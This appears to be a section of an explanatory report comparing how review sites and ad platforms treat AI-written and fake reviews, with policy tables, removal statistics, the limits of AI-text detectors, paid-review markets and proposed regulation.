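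| Site and date of policy | May customers write with AI? | What may a business do? | What happens on a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2026 (AI: December 2024) | Yes, about a genuine experience | Ask for an unbiased review, but not write, edit or pay for one | Removal, suspended accounts, withheld payments, possible legal action |
| Google Maps, August 2026 | The review must reflect a real experience | Ask, but not offer rewards or request specific content | Removal, restricted accounts, a block on posts about a place |
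| Google Product Ratings, August 2026 | Not if AI "primarily" generated the review | Reward reviews if it discloses this and accepts any opinion | Removal, a blocked feed, a suspended account |
| Yelp, 2024 and February 2026 | No, not even to revise | Not ask or pay for reviews | Removal or filtering, closed accounts, public alerts on the business's page |
| Trustpilot, December 2024 | Yes, about a genuine experience | Not supply fake reviews | Removal |
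| Tripadvisor, March 2025 | No, if Tripadvisor identifies the review as AI-written | Not reward customers or staff for positive reviews | Removal, warnings and penalties for businesses |

Some of these penalties are harsh on honest customers. If Amazon removes a review for breaking its guidelines, the customer can't review that product again, even if the removal was a mistake.

### Writing help from the review site

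Yelp bans reviews drafted with AI but also wants reviewers to give more detail. In 2025 it adjusted its recommendation software, which decides which reviews to feature, to better detect reviews that say too little about the customer's experience. This gives someone who writes only "Great pizza" a reason to add detail, which a chatbot could supply in seconds.

Yelp's own writing aid is a list of topics for reviewers to cover, which it expanded in January 2024. Localogy's *Yelp Releases a Barrage of AI-Powered Features* (2024) describes the topics as "a sort of template". The list is compatible with the ban because customers still have to remember what happened and find the words, but it can influence what they mention. If a pillow shop's page suggested comfort and delivery as topics but not smell, Denise might never mention the chemicals.

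A tool that wrote sentences for a customer would conflict with Yelp's 2024 guidelines, which cover any AI tool. The February 2026 wording refers only to "third-party" tools, so it would not rule out one that Yelp built itself. With its own tool, unlike an outside chatbot, Yelp could keep the customer's notes and compare them with the finished review. But if the tool worked like Rytr's and added details that the customer had not typed, Yelp would be helping to falsify reviews.

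Yelp already publishes AI summaries of businesses. The conflict with its ban is limited because a summary isn't presented as one customer's account.

### Who labels an AI-generated ad

Google leaves the labelling of AI-generated ads to the advertiser. On its Product Ratings page, it tells advertisers that the EU, India and New York require labels or disclosures on certain ads made or edited with AI. Advertisers can put a label in the ad itself or use a labelling setting, which Google planned to introduce gradually during July 2026 in Google Ads and its other advertising tools. Google sells YouTube ads through Google Ads, so a pillow seller who runs an avatar video on YouTube has to make this choice.

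The notice does not mention California, whose governor signed a similar law in September. These laws put duties on the advertiser, so the seller can't avoid them by moving the video to TikTok or Instagram, whatever labelling tools those platforms provide.

Like the EU icons, the label doesn't show whether any customer had the experience described. It also relies on advertisers to declare their use of AI, and a company willing to make up a customer has little reason to disclose that the customer is synthetic.

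### What the sites remove

The platforms publish large removal figures, but they count different things:

| Site | Year | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 2025 | Blocked or removed more than 292 million reviews that broke its policies, and published more than 1 billion |
| Yelp | 2025 | Filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews, out of about 22 million reviews submitted |
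| Tripadvisor | 2024 | Removed 2.7 million fraudulent reviews, and 214,000 AI-generated ones |
| Trustpilot | 2024 | Removed 4.5 million fake reviews, 90% of them automatically |
| Amazon | 2023 | Stopped more than 250 million suspected fake reviews |

The Google figures come from Google's *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*, and the Amazon figure comes from Amazon. The number of AI-generated reviews comes from Tripadvisor (2025), and the total number of fraudulent reviews comes from Hospitality Today's *Trust in travel*. Trustpilot's figures come from SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*.

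On Google Maps, blocked reviews made up roughly 22% of the total. Not all of them were fake, since Google also removes personal attacks and off-topic reviews. Yelp suspected that about 2% of the reviews it received were written with AI. The actual share could be higher or lower, depending on how many AI reviews Yelp's software missed and how many reviews it flagged by mistake.

None of these totals shows how many fake reviews got through. If a company removes twice as many as the year before, it may have improved its software or received twice as many fakes. To tell the difference, someone would have to investigate a random sample of the reviews that stayed up.

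Tripadvisor's main problem in 2024 appears to have been "review boosting", in which businesses or their staff promote themselves, rather than AI. Boosting accounted for 54% of fake review activity. Tripadvisor linked 360,000 of the reviews it removed to schemes that rewarded employees for positive reviews, compared with 214,000 for AI. It also sent warnings to about 9,000 businesses over rewards.

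### Why AI text is weak evidence of a fake

A site that screens millions of reviews will accuse many honest people even if its software rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of those people wrote themselves. These rates and the shares of AI text below are made up for illustration. If customers wrote 5% of Yelp's 22 million reviews with AI, the detector would correctly flag 990,000 and wrongly flag 209,000, so about one accusation in six would be false. If they wrote only 1% with AI, the same detector would correctly flag 198,000 and wrongly flag about 218,000, so more than half of the accusations would be false.

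Yelp says the reviews it filtered "exhibited characteristics of AI-generated content", which is a more careful claim than saying that AI wrote them. A reviewer might have an order number to prove a purchase, but few could prove that they typed the review themselves.

Even a perfect detector would only show whether a person or an AI wrote a review. An analysis of Amazon reviews, described in TechRadar's *I'm an AI expert and here's why fake AI reviews are going*, found that 93% of the reviews suspected of being wholly or partly AI-generated came from verified purchases, meaning that the reviewer had bought the product through Amazon. Some of these buyers may simply have wanted help with their writing, but sellers may also have secretly refunded some of them.

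In the same analysis, 74% of the AI-generated reviews gave five stars, compared with 56% of the others, and only 10% gave one star, compared with 21%. A chatbot's cheerful tone can't easily explain this, since the reviewer normally picks the stars. The difference gives some reason to suspect that sellers who buy positive reviews use AI more than ordinary customers do. Another possibility is that angry customers are willing to write their own complaints, while satisfied customers with little to say may ask AI for help.

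Other evidence distinguishes fake reviews from polished ones better. In 2025, Yelp put 363 alerts on business pages after it detected many suspicious positive reviews from a single IP address, or reviewers with possible links to groups that trade reviews. A researcher quoted by ABC News argued that platforms should look at how bad actors behave instead of discouraging legitimate users from using AI.

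Purchase records also help identify fake reviews, but not on every site. Trustpilot lets people review a shop if they abandoned an order because its website was slow, so a review there without a purchase isn't necessarily fake.

### The market for human-written fakes

AI detectors don't help when a business pays a person to write a fake review. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, October 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes markets where businesses obtain five-star reviews for Amazon and Google. Sellers offer free products or commissions, often openly on Facebook, and specialised websites coordinate reviews by people or bots. A recruit who orders the product and writes the praise herself would have a purchase record and human prose, and she might even have used the product, but the seller would still have paid for her opinion.

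Osborne questions whether platforms want to solve the problem, since they may profit from letting it continue. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating Amazon's marketing practices, including whether the company has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against it. A marketplace earns money when inflated ratings sell more goods, but it loses out if shoppers stop believing ratings, as Osborne acknowledges.

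The report recommends bans, lower search rankings and consumer warnings for businesses that cheat. Google has promised the CMA similar warnings for UK businesses. The report also recommends legally requiring platforms to detect and report fraud, and the reporting could produce more comparable figures than those companies now choose to publish. Osborne expects little from teaching shoppers to spot fakes, which is plausible if many fakes come from real buyers.

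Social media companies would also have duties, including stricter bans on search terms and better checks on their advertising customers. Yelp's experience supports involving them. In 2025 it sent other platforms more than 1,020 reports of content on their sites in which people tried to buy or trade reviews. Only 60% of the reports led to action, though that was an improvement on 2024.

The FTC is considering duties for advertising platforms too, but to address impersonation rather than reviews. In September 2026 it published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which asks for comments before the agency proposes a rule. The agency wrote that search engines, social media and marketplaces have amplified impersonation scams and "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", according to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026).

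A rule against impersonating individuals could help people such as Emily Schuman, the blogger who had to complain to Meta for weeks before an ad with her copied image came down. It would be less useful against an avatar that plays a satisfied customer, because the avatar doesn't impersonate any specific person. A platform could confirm that the pillow seller is a real company without knowing whether any customer had used the pillow.
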